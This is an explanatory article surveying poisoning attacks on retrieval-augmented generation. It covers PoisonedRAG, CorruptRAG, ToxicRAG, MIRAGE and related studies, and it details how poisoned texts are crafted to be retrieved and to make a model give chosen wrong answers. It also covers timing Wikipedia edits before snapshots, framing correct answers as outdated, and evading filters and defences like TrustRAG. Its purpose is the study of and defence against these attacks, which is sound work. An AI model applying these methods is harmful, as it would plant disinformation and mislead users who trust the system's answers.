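# Threat models for poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: disinformation, biased portrayals and financial misinformation

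## Retrieval-augmented generation and the parts of a threat model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches texts from an outside collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020 to make language models less prone to stating plausible falsehoods and relying on outdated knowledge. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use RAG, as do many assistants that companies run over their own files.

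The design also lets outsiders who can add text to the collection change what the model reads, and so what it tells users, without altering the model itself. Researchers call this poisoning, and the added material poisoned text. Poisoning dominates research on attacking RAG. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 attack papers and found that 42 describe attacks that plant material before retrieval begins. Of the 56 defence papers in the same survey, only 4 focus on protecting the collection at that stage.

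### How a RAG system produces an answer

The collection, called the knowledge base, is a fixed store of documents or, in some systems, the live web. The retriever picks the few texts that look most relevant to a question, and the language model then writes the answer.

Before users ask questions, the operator of a fixed store cuts its documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. When a user asks a question, the retriever turns it into a vector and scores every text. In simplified notation, score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *f*(*T*)), where *Q* is the question, *T* is a text, *f* is the encoder and Sim measures how close two vectors are. A common choice for Sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The retriever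 keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores, and the system adds them to the model's input with the question.

A visitor asks an imaginary museum's chatbot when the museum opens on Sundays. The chatbot has four texts and fetches two of them (*k* = 2).

| Text in the knowledge base | Similarity score | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours (Sundays from 11:00) | 0.86 | Yes |
| Holiday closures | 0.71 | Yes |
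| Ticket prices | 0.58 | No |
| History of the building | 0.22 | No |

The model reads the top two texts and answers "11:00". Suppose a prankster then adds a fifth text, which gives a different Sunday time and scores 0.88. The new text pushes the note on holiday closures out of the top two, so the model has to answer from two texts that contradict each other. It may still choose the right one.

The attacker must therefore meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must fetch the poisoned text for the question, and the model must then answer as the attacker wants. Meeting one condition does not ensure the other is met. A text that merely repeats the question would score very high in retrieval but contain no false answer for the model to copy.

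On the live web, a search engine handles most of the retrieval. AI search, meaning a chatbot or search engine that writes its answer from pages it has just retrieved, may run a few searches per question. A deep-research agent runs many and compiles a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that an attacker cannot predict the wording of those searches, and that even a highly relevant page on the open web may not be retrieved.

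### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and researchers test a system against it. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker wants a set of chosen questions to receive chosen wrong answers. The attacker knows the questions but not the victim's retriever, language model or prompts, and can add one document per question to the store but cannot alter or delete existing ones. Changing any of these conditions may make the same attack trivial or impossible, so a success rate means very little without its threat model.

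Attackers' goals differ in how easily anyone can check whether they were achieved. The easiest to check is a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. In the stock example, from Zou and colleagues, the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" is paired with the answer "Tim Cook", long the head of Apple. They also mention a false statement that a company is facing bankruptcy. A slanted answer is harder to check because it may contain no checkable falsehood and there is no answer key for bias. *Confundo* (2026) lists answers with a particular bias or opinion as a separate objective from wrong answers and invented content.

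Promotion is a narrower goal, in which the attacker studied by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov wants a report to name a chosen product, service or concept and cite a page containing the attacker's text, without making the rest of the report worse. Refusal differs from the other goals because the attacker benefits when the system doesn't answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that make a system reply "I don't know" to selected questions, and others that make it refuse whenever a question contains a trigger, such as a company's name.

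Threat models usually distinguish attackers by knowledge, with white-box attackers able to inspect the component under attack and black-box attackers unable to. The white-box case is plausible because some operators use retrievers that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG program from NVIDIA whose default retriever is public. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

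Papers differ in what they mean by a "black-box" attacker. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker can query the retriever and see what it returns. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever, and in *Confundo* the attacker cannot query any part of the target system. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore describe attackers with quite different opportunities to test their attacks beforehand.

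Whether the attacker knows the question in advance matters just as much. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, every attack that aims at a particular wrong answer assumes this knowledge. The trigger-based attacks don't need the exact question, but they require more knowledge of the retriever, in the form of white-box access.

In most of this work, the attacker's capability is insert-only access, which Tran and colleagues describe as being able to add documents but not read or delete existing ones. Capability also covers how many texts the attacker may add, but not changes to the user's question, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues explicitly exclude.

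### Routes to write access

All these attackers need a way to get text into the knowledge base. If the operator built it from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit an article. If it comes from the wider web, the attacker can publish fake news or set up a website, and *RefineRAG* (2026) adds posts on forums that the system indexes. Pages that ordinary users can write to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, are called user-generated content. Inside a company, the attacker may be an employee. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists enterprise wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as private entry points.

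An attacker may need only ordinary editing rights. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a black-box attacker. It also notes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which performs the similarity search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding system has to enforce those permissions.

Each route has a different weakness for the attacker. Wiki editors can undo a change, and forum moderators can delete a post. A new website stays up, but searches may never return it. An insider can put a file straight into the store, but the attacker must first have an insider. Much of the literature ignores these differences. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov object that research on RAG poisoning generally assumes write access, which is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. *ToxicRAG* states that its evaluation does not cover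 whether a real deployment would grant such access.

Zou and colleagues, like later papers, say that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The figure comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study of model training data. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot process reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently.

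The researchers calculated how often an attacker could exploit that gap. They used earlier snapshots to predict when the process would reach each article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. They used 18 months of edit history to work out how long editors take to undo bad edits; roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. For each article, they calculated the probability that a malicious edit would survive until the snapshot, setting it to 0 if the edit came too late. They then searched for the edit timing that gave the highest average probability across all articles, and that average was 0.065.

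The expected share of articles in which a single well-timed edit would enter the next snapshot is 6.5%. The researchers calculated this figure without editing any articles. They didn't account for limits on editing or bans on IP addresses, which they expected to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. But they were otherwise cautious, allowing only one attempt per article when an attacker could try again. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

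The estimate applies reasonably well to a RAG system that loads a Wikipedia snapshot into its store. It applies poorly to AI search, because a system that reads the live page loses the false text as soon as an editor removes it. Since the attack by Zou and colleagues needs only a few texts per question, the share of all Wikipedia articles that can be poisoned matters less to an attacker than the chance of poisoning the few articles relevant to the target question.

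### Neighbouring attacks

Poisoning a knowledge base resembles several other attacks on language models, and the names overlap in the literature.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-base poisoning | Documents that a RAG system may fetch | In answers for which the retriever fetches them |
| Training-data poisoning | Examples from which a developer trains a model or retriever | In the trained component, wherever anyone uses it |
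| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in the model's input, for instance in a web page | In any session where the model reads and obeys them |
| Jailbreaking | A prompt that gets around the model's restrictions | In the attacker's own session |

Training-data poisoning requires the attacker to reach the model before its release, which Zou and colleagues consider difficult when the model comes from a company such as Meta or Google. It is also harder to undo, because a model that has learned from a false document may need retraining, whereas the operator of a RAG system can delete the document. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, while in knowledge-base poisoning the user is usually the victim.

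Sources disagree about where knowledge-base poisoning ends and prompt injection begins. Tran and colleagues separate documents that serve as misleading evidence from documents that carry instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, so it places knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, along with every other attack that works through material the model takes in at run time. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both false information and malicious instructions. The narrower distinction is more useful for defence, because a filter that searches retrieved pages for commands will not catch a page that only states a false phone number.

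### Data voids and generative engine optimization

Poisoned text competes with everything else on its subject. A data void is a topic with few reliable sources, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applied it to search terms for which the available data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic", and described how people with ideological, economic or political agendas exploit these voids.

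The idea predates AI search but fits RAG closely, because a retriever returns its top *k* texts even when few good ones are available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested the reverse case by adding correct texts to the knowledge base. On a standard set of search questions, the success rate of one attack, CorruptRAG-AS, fell from 89% to 14%.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing web content so that AI search retrieves and repeats it, much as search engine optimization aims for a high place in a list of links. *GEO* (2023), the paper that introduced the term, reported that rewriting a source could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, and that adding quotations, statistics and citations helped most. Honest businesses use these methods, and an attacker can use them to promote a false claim. However, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) notes that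 the 2023 benchmark placed the rewritten text directly in the model's input beside a fixed set of competitors. The benchmark therefore did not test the retrieval condition, which may be the harder of the two on the open web.

### From a written text to a harmed reader

A poisoned text causes harm through a chain of events. Someone puts the text where a system can find it. A retriever fetches it for a question, and the model bases its answer on it. A reader believes the answer and then acts on it, perhaps by selling a share, changing a vote or calling a phone number. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, another entry in the catalogue, includes the reader in the attack. The content is meant to influence a user, and it "abuses the trust the user has in the system".

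The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of target questions that receive the answer the attacker wanted. In a typical experiment, the researchers put the poisoned text into the knowledge base themselves, ask the question and inspect the answer. The rate therefore covers retrieval and adoption, the middle of the chain. It does not measure whether an attacker could get the text into the knowledge base, or what happens once someone reads the answer.

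The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of each link, given that the earlier links held. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov apply this to the middle of the chain. In their attack, the probability that a report mentions the promoted product equals the probability that the search returns the altered page, times the probability of a mention once it has. The same calculation can include earlier and later links. Suppose that an edit has a 6.5% chance of entering a Wikipedia snapshot and that, once in the store, it changes the answer 90% of the time. The attacker then has just under a 6% chance of changing the answer. If one reader in five believed the answer and one believer in ten acted on it, a given reader would have about a 0.1% chance of acting on the falsehood. The one-in-five and one-in-ten figures are invented, and an attack success rate doesn't measure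 either of them. It also doesn't measure how many people ask the question, which determines whether 0.1% amounts to nobody or to thousands of people.

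## PoisonedRAG: a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, is a common reference point for later attacks and defences. In its best-known result, adding five short texts per question to about 2.7 million genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The success rate on other systems depends largely on how many correct texts the model receives along with the poisoned ones.

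### The attacker's objective

The attacker picks *M* target questions and a target answer for each, and can add *N* texts per question to the knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the stored texts, or inspect or query the language model. A white-box attacker can use the retriever to compute similarity scores privately, but a black-box attacker has no access to it.

Let *D* be the existing knowledge base, Γ the set of poisoned texts, and *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) the *k* texts that the retriever fetches for question *Q* from the two combined. For target questions *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ and target answers *R*₁ to *R*ₘ, the attacker's problem is:

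maximise over Γ: (1/*M*) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(*Q*ᵢ; *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer matches the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by *M* is the attack success rate. The attacker looks for the set of texts that maximizes this rate.

The formula does not penalise side effects, but they were small. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, black-box poisoned texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who spot-checks a poisoned system with ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

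The attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because computing the success rate would require access to the hidden store and model. Even with full access, searching for the best wording would take a lot of computation, and a text tuned to one model might fail on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with the retrieval condition and the generation condition, which an attacker can approximate without using the target system.

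### Two conditions and a text in two parts

Both conditions follow from the formula. The retrieval condition is needed because a text outside *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) cannot affect the answer. For the generation condition, Zou and colleagues require the model to give the target answer when the poisoned text is the only text provided. They reason that a text that produces the target answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other texts.

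That step is a rule of thumb, because a text that succeeds alone may still fail when a correct text appears beside it. Not every attack has to meet the condition in this strict form, either. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) presents an attack whose wrong answer appears only when the model combines a poisoned text with a genuine one.

The two conditions can conflict because the wording most likely to be retrieved differs from the wording most likely to make the model give the chosen wrong answer. Zou and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, by adding each half of their poisoned text separately.

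| Text added (five copies or versions per question) | Share of fetched texts that were poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

PoisonedRAG uses a separate part of the text to meet each condition: *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where ⊕ means joining end to end. *S* gets the text retrieved, and *I* carries the false claim. In the black-box version, *S* is the target question, because no other text resembles the question more closely and repeating it does not contradict the false claim. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and changes its words to raise the similarity score further.

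In the usual example, the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker has a language model write a passage of about 30 words with the false claim that Cook took the post in 2024. The attacker then checks whether a model given only this passage answers "Tim Cook", and has the passage rewritten if it doesn't. Each passage took between one and three requests on average. The attacker puts the question in front of each of five such passages and adds them to the store.

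When a user asks the question, the store still contains a genuine text stating that Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019. But the five poisoned texts open with the user's exact words and score higher than the genuine one. If the system fetches five texts, all five are poisoned, and the model answers from sources that agree on the wrong answer.

### Results on three question sets

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard datasets. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. In the default setup, the public retriever Contriever fetched five texts and Google's PaLM 2 model generated the answer.

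| Dataset | Genuine texts | Correct answers without an attack | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (questions that require several facts) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing searches) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

Across eight language models, including GPT-4, the black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. Knowing the retriever helped little and on HotpotQA mostly lowered the success rate. The researchers suspect that changing the question's words did slight damage to the meaning of the text. Keeping the retriever secret therefore gives an operator very little protection against this attack.

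The size of the store hardly mattered either. In a chatbot built on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, black-box attacks succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. Genuine texts interfere with the attack only if the retriever fetches them, and adding millions of passages on other subjects does not change which ones it fetches.

The baselines show how attacks perform when they meet only one condition. Strings optimised to make a model produce the target answer succeeded on 2% of questions from Natural Questions, because the retriever never fetched them. Meaningless character strings optimised for retrieval made up nearly all the retrieved passages but succeeded on 1%. Planted instructions to give the target answer, a form of prompt injection, succeeded on 62%. On HotpotQA, though, the false passage succeeded on all 100 questions even without the question placed in front of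 it.

The default set-up favours the attacker, with five poisoned texts competing for five places. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such tests measure whether a model goes along with material the attacker dominates, and not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. Zou and colleagues did run a more demanding test, in which they fixed how many of the five fetched texts were poisoned. The black-box results were:

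| Poisoned texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A single poisoned text among five still succeeded about half the time. This is arguably more worrying than the 97%, because it is easier to imagine an attacker planting one document than five.

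The attack succeeded less often against more elaborate systems, but they did not stop it. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess retrieved texts before relying on them, gave the attacker's answer to between 73% and 87% of questions in the black-box setting. An agent that ran its own searches step by step gave the attacker's answer to 72% of questions on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

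Zou and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. GPT-4 correctly named the writer of the carol "What Child Is This?" because a genuine text was still among the five retrieved. In another case, the poisoned text gave an ion a false name but also mentioned that it is "typically known as" acetate, and GPT-3.5 took the correct name from that text.

### The harms named and the questions tested

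Zou and colleagues name four harms: disinformation, product recommendations that favour one brand, a false statement that a company faces bankruptcy, and harmful health misinformation. Their main experiments target general-knowledge questions, such as when Apple's iPhone SE came out, who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme and which mineral is the most stable at the Earth's surface.

The bankruptcy example resembles these questions in form because it has a definite true answer, but the documents would be different. A financial assistant reads dated filings and news reports, some of which contradict older ones for legitimate reasons. Researchers have since tested false financial content specifically. Health questions often have short factual answers too, but the experiments did not examine them separately, so they don't show whether models are more careful when an error could injure someone.

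Brand bias is furthest from what Zou and colleagues tested, because they deliberately left out open-ended questions such as "Which laptop should I buy?" A model that recommends the attacker's brand might have done so without the poisoning, so measuring the attack would require comparing recommendations before and after the poisoning, over many runs.

Zou and colleagues also provide some more direct evidence on disinformation. They tested the attack on 100 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the system must decide whether the fetched texts support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. The system gave the attacker's wrong verdict for 97% of claims in the black-box setting and 88% in the white-box setting. An AI fact-checker that reads from a poisoned store could therefore endorse false claims. But a disinformation campaign has to reach many people, who ask about a subject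 in many different ways, whereas the attacker in this threat model prepares for one question at a time.

### What happens when more correct texts are available

RAG Security Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. The default system retrieves five texts and answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of 100 target questions from Natural Questions, well below the 97% originally reported, even though Zhang and colleagues used the original code.

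The difference came mainly from the model used to write the false passages. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a convincing passage within the permitted number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 was used instead, success against the same system rose to 84%. Retrieval was not the cause, since poisoned texts still filled 96% of the retrieval slots. The researchers chose the weaker model for budget reasons, estimating that running the attack on this dataset cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4. An attacker targeting only a handful of questions would not have to pay that much.

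The benchmark's test with added correct texts came in two sizes, with 5 or 30 such texts for every target question.

| Attack on Natural Questions | Original store | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate also fell on the other four datasets. With 5 correct texts added, it dropped from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA and from 65% to 35% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. CorruptRAG-AK, a later attack whose texts present the correct answer as outdated, was consistently more robust. On MS-MARCO, it still succeeded on 44% of questions with 30 texts added.

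One way correct texts protect the answer is by competing for the *k* places, so that fewer poisoned texts reach the model. In the original store, the system retrieved only one correct text among the five for most questions, even without an attack, and the poisoned texts easily displaced it. Adding 5 correct texts cut the poisoned share of the retrieved texts from 96% to 48%.

The passages that state the right answer also corroborate one another when the model reads them. Competition for places cannot explain the whole drop to 11%, because poisoned texts still took 48% of the five places, or slightly more than two. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues with a fixed mixture, two poisoned texts out of five succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the models and the false passages differed, but the genuine texts also differed. In the original store, the remaining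 places mostly go to passages that are on the subject but don't answer the question, whereas in the enlarged store they go to passages that state the right answer and so contradict the false claim several times.

The same distinction explains why fetching more texts is a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions store stayed highly effective however many texts the system fetched, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. Zou and colleagues had earlier fetched 50 texts instead of five, and attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA. The success rate rose again when the attacker added more poisoned texts.

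The protective effect in this benchmark is probably a best case. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts to support the correct answer, and the researchers put the target question in front of each one, which gave the correct texts the same retrieval advantage that PoisonedRAG gives to false ones. Genuine web pages and encyclopedia articles are not worded to match a user's question. An operator could add matching texts, but only for questions they expect someone to attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried the stronger writing models only against the original store, so a better-equipped attacker might do better than 11%.

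### Topics with few correct texts

An encyclopedia tends to state a fact in one article and link to it from others, so a knowledge database built from Wikipedia has few texts that contradict a poisoned one. The question of who OpenAI's chief executive is makes an easy target in such a database, but it would be among the harder ones to poison on the live web, where many pages name the right person.

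Other facts appear in few documents anywhere. Sometimes only one organisation has a reason to publish them, as with a clinic's telephone number or a company's rule on expenses. The company's document store may well contain only one current version of that rule. Few reports cover a news event in its first hours, and there may never be many about a local council candidate or a small listed company.

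Denials are even scarcer, because before a rumour starts, hardly anyone writes that a solvent company is not bankrupt or that a safe product has not been recalled. An attacker who invents such a claim therefore competes with texts that are about the right company but don't address the claim, roughly like the irrelevant passages in the original Natural Questions store. Of the harms Zou and colleagues name, the false bankruptcy report fits this description best. A false claim about a long-established vaccine would fit it badly, because health agencies and medical sites have answered most of the obvious questions many times.

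The number of texts is only a rough guide to protection. Ten pages that copy the same mistaken press release provide no independent check, and an attacker can add pages too.

### Defences

Zou and colleagues tried four defences, and none stopped the attack. Rewording the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matched the opening of the poisoned texts, lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack evidently works even when the user doesn't type the exact words the attacker expected. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the five passages differ. Fetching more texts helped only partly, as described above.

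The remaining defence used perplexity to detect poor-quality text. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The defence could not catch the poisoned texts without also flagging many genuine ones. A language model had written the false passages, and they read like ordinary prose.

Zhang and colleagues found that one defence, TrustRAG, worked much better against PoisonedRAG. It groups the fetched texts by similarity, discards suspicious groups and has the model draw on its own knowledge as well. This cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. However, TrustRAG often discarded all five texts when every one of them was genuine, and in most settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an ordinary system that was not under attack. It may be a poor choice for an operator who installed RAG because the model's own knowledge was out of date.

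How researchers count successes also affects which defence appears to work. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained the target answer, and reading the answers themselves gave similar figures, such as 92% against 97% for GPT-4. The two measures agree less when the model receives texts supporting both the correct and false answers. In tests with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, Dahal and Xiong placed one poisoned text per HotpotQA question in the store. Of 100 answers, 60 contained the attacker's answer, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was uncertain about 9, while the others mentioned the false claim without accepting it.

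In that test, TrustRAG left the number of mentions unchanged at 60 but reduced endorsements from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong also added an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and endorsements rose from 35 to 61. Such an instruction is the easiest defence to add and the one an operator might try first.

A filter that inspects each text can learn to recognise poisoned texts by the target question inside them, without detecting anything false. PoisonedRAG's code produces texts that contain the question. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least 8 used poisoned texts of this kind. When they removed the question from the original poisoned texts, the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

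The retriever in their test still fetched 93% of the shortened texts. Zou and colleagues' corresponding figure on Natural Questions was 48%, so the fall in retrieval when an attacker leaves out the question seems to vary a good deal with the retrieval set-up. Where the fall is small, published detection rates are a poor guide to how often a defence would catch an attacker who has read the same papers.

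### Newer models

Better models have not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models from 2025 and earlier and found all of them substantially vulnerable, although Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted markedly better than the rest. Progress in language models helps attackers write poisoned texts as well as helping defenders resist them. When GPT-4.1 both wrote the poisoned texts and answered the questions, the attack succeeded 84% of the time, the same rate as against GPT-4o-mini.

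In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted harmful instructions instead of false facts. Success rates also varied widely between models, from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4, in a small test of 15 scenarios per model.

Korn kept the model, GPT-5-mini, fixed and varied the system around it. The test used 921 Natural Questions for which a search of the clean store returned a correct text in the top ten. Korn added one poisoned text per question, written with the CorruptRAG-AK method. An ordinary RAG system that read ten texts at once gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack, even though nine of the ten texts were genuine.

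The rate was 24.4% in a recursive design, where the model uses code to work through a larger body of material on the topic piece by piece. Both systems had answered about 92% of the questions correctly without an attack, so the recursive design's greater resistance did not come with lower ordinary accuracy. Some of that resistance may come from redundancy, since the design can consult more genuine material than ten passages contain. A third system assigned each text to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It failed to answer 41.4% of questions even when the store was clean, though Korn cautions that differences from the original debate design may be partly to blame.

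## Attackers with one document, an unknown question or an unknown system

In its standard form, PoisonedRAG gives the attacker five documents per question and advance knowledge of the user's exact words. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have limited the attacker to one document, or hidden the user's question or the whole system from the attacker. *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on AI fact-checkers, lists three ways earlier work overestimated the attacker: poisoned texts outnumbered genuine ones, the model did not have to justify its answer, and the system had no reliable sources to consult.

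### One document per question

*DenialRAG* argues that an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph, publish one page or change one entry in an internal store, but is less likely to control several coordinated documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add that planting more texts takes more resources and is easier to detect. They also checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer, though a single poisoned text still has to compete with any that do.

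CorruptRAG tries to make the system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attacker knows the question and the correct answer but cannot read the document store and cannot inspect or query the retriever or the language model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could learn the correct answer by asking the system beforehand. This fits poorly with the assumption that the attacker cannot make queries, but the attacker could look up the answers to most of the test questions in an encyclopedia.

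As in PoisonedRAG, the poisoned text opens with the question so that the retriever fetches it. The rest states that the correct answer is out of date and that the attacker's answer has replaced it. This gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine texts retrieved with it. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template, and the other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose.

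The tests used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and the system retrieved five texts per question. Across four OpenAI models, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time, while black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. Retrieval cannot explain the gap, because both attacks got their text into the top five for nearly every question. Korn compared CorruptRAG-AK with a plainly written false passage and found something similar. In three of the four system designs tested, most of CorruptRAG-AK's advantage came from how it presented the claim, not from better retrieval.

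The wording of CorruptRAG texts also gets past filters that look for commands. A detector built on a language model caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine texts.

*ToxicRAG* (September 2026) replaces the bare claim that an answer is outdated with a fabricated account of how it changed. In the document, the attacker acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it and names a series of institutions that supposedly accept the new one. The attacker writes this document without using any output from the target system. Against four small open models, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO.

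The stores in this test were far smaller than the dataset names suggest. The Natural Questions store held between 115 and 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million, plus a poisoned document for each of the 100 questions. Nearly half the store was poisoned, as were 47% of the texts the retriever fetched. The MS-MARCO store held 9,139 genuine passages, which is closer to an ordinary deployment. There, poisoned documents made up only 14% of the fetched texts, and ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack was at most 4 percentage points.

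The results also vary between runs. A second Natural Questions run, listed with the same model, retriever and default settings, gave 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than the 5 to 9 points by which ToxicRAG beat the other attacks on this dataset, so the ranking of the attacks is uncertain.

### A question the attacker has not seen

In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker doesn't know the store's contents, the retriever, the model or its instructions, and has no sample of users' questions. The attacker can add one document, made by falsifying one or many facts in a genuine one, such as a news article or a medical guideline. The attacker therefore still picks the subject, but has to guess which questions people will ask about it.

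To make that guess, the attack uses a language model to invent questions that six kinds of reader, from novices to analysts, might ask about the chosen facts. It works some of these questions into the false document, then revises the document repeatedly, using a stand-in retriever and a stand-in language model to estimate how well each draft would do. If the invented questions resemble real ones, the target system's retriever should fetch the document for the real ones too.

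Chen and colleagues tested this on three collections of long documents: biomedical literature (BioASQ), company financial reports (FinQA) and accounts of world events (TiEBe). In each of 1,000 trials per collection, they added one false document, asked a real question from the dataset that the attack had never used, and then removed the document. GPT-4o mini answered from the top five retrieved texts.

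The published success rates cover only the trials in which the retriever fetched the false document. The last column shows these rates multiplied by the retrieval rate, which gives the share of all trials in which the attack worked.

| Collection | What the attacker falsifies | Document fetched | Success once fetched | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
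| FinQA | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| BioASQ | Facts throughout a document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| FinQA | Facts throughout a document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| TiEBe | Facts throughout a document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

An attacker who targets a single fact doesn't need to know the exact wording of the user's question. But the success rate falls below 20% when one document must work for any question users might ask about a longer source. On FinQA, the overall success rate in that setting was only slightly higher than the 16.8% for an adapted version of PoisonedRAG.

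Fetching more texts did not protect the system. On BioASQ, when the retriever fetched 20 texts instead of five, it fetched the false document 95.1% of the time, up from 75.7%. Once the document was fetched, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time, down from 78.3%, so overall success stayed at about 60%. A GPT-4o mini detector recognised only 2.6% of the false documents.

### A system the attacker cannot inspect or query

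*Confundo* (February 2026) accounts for document splitting and variation in how users word a question, which many laboratory tests leave out. When an operator splits documents into passages, the cut may fall in the middle of a poisoned text, which can leave the part that resembles the question in one passage and the false claim in another. Users may also phrase the question differently from the attacker. The attacker knows what the question means but cannot see or query any part of the system, and doesn't know where it will cut the document.

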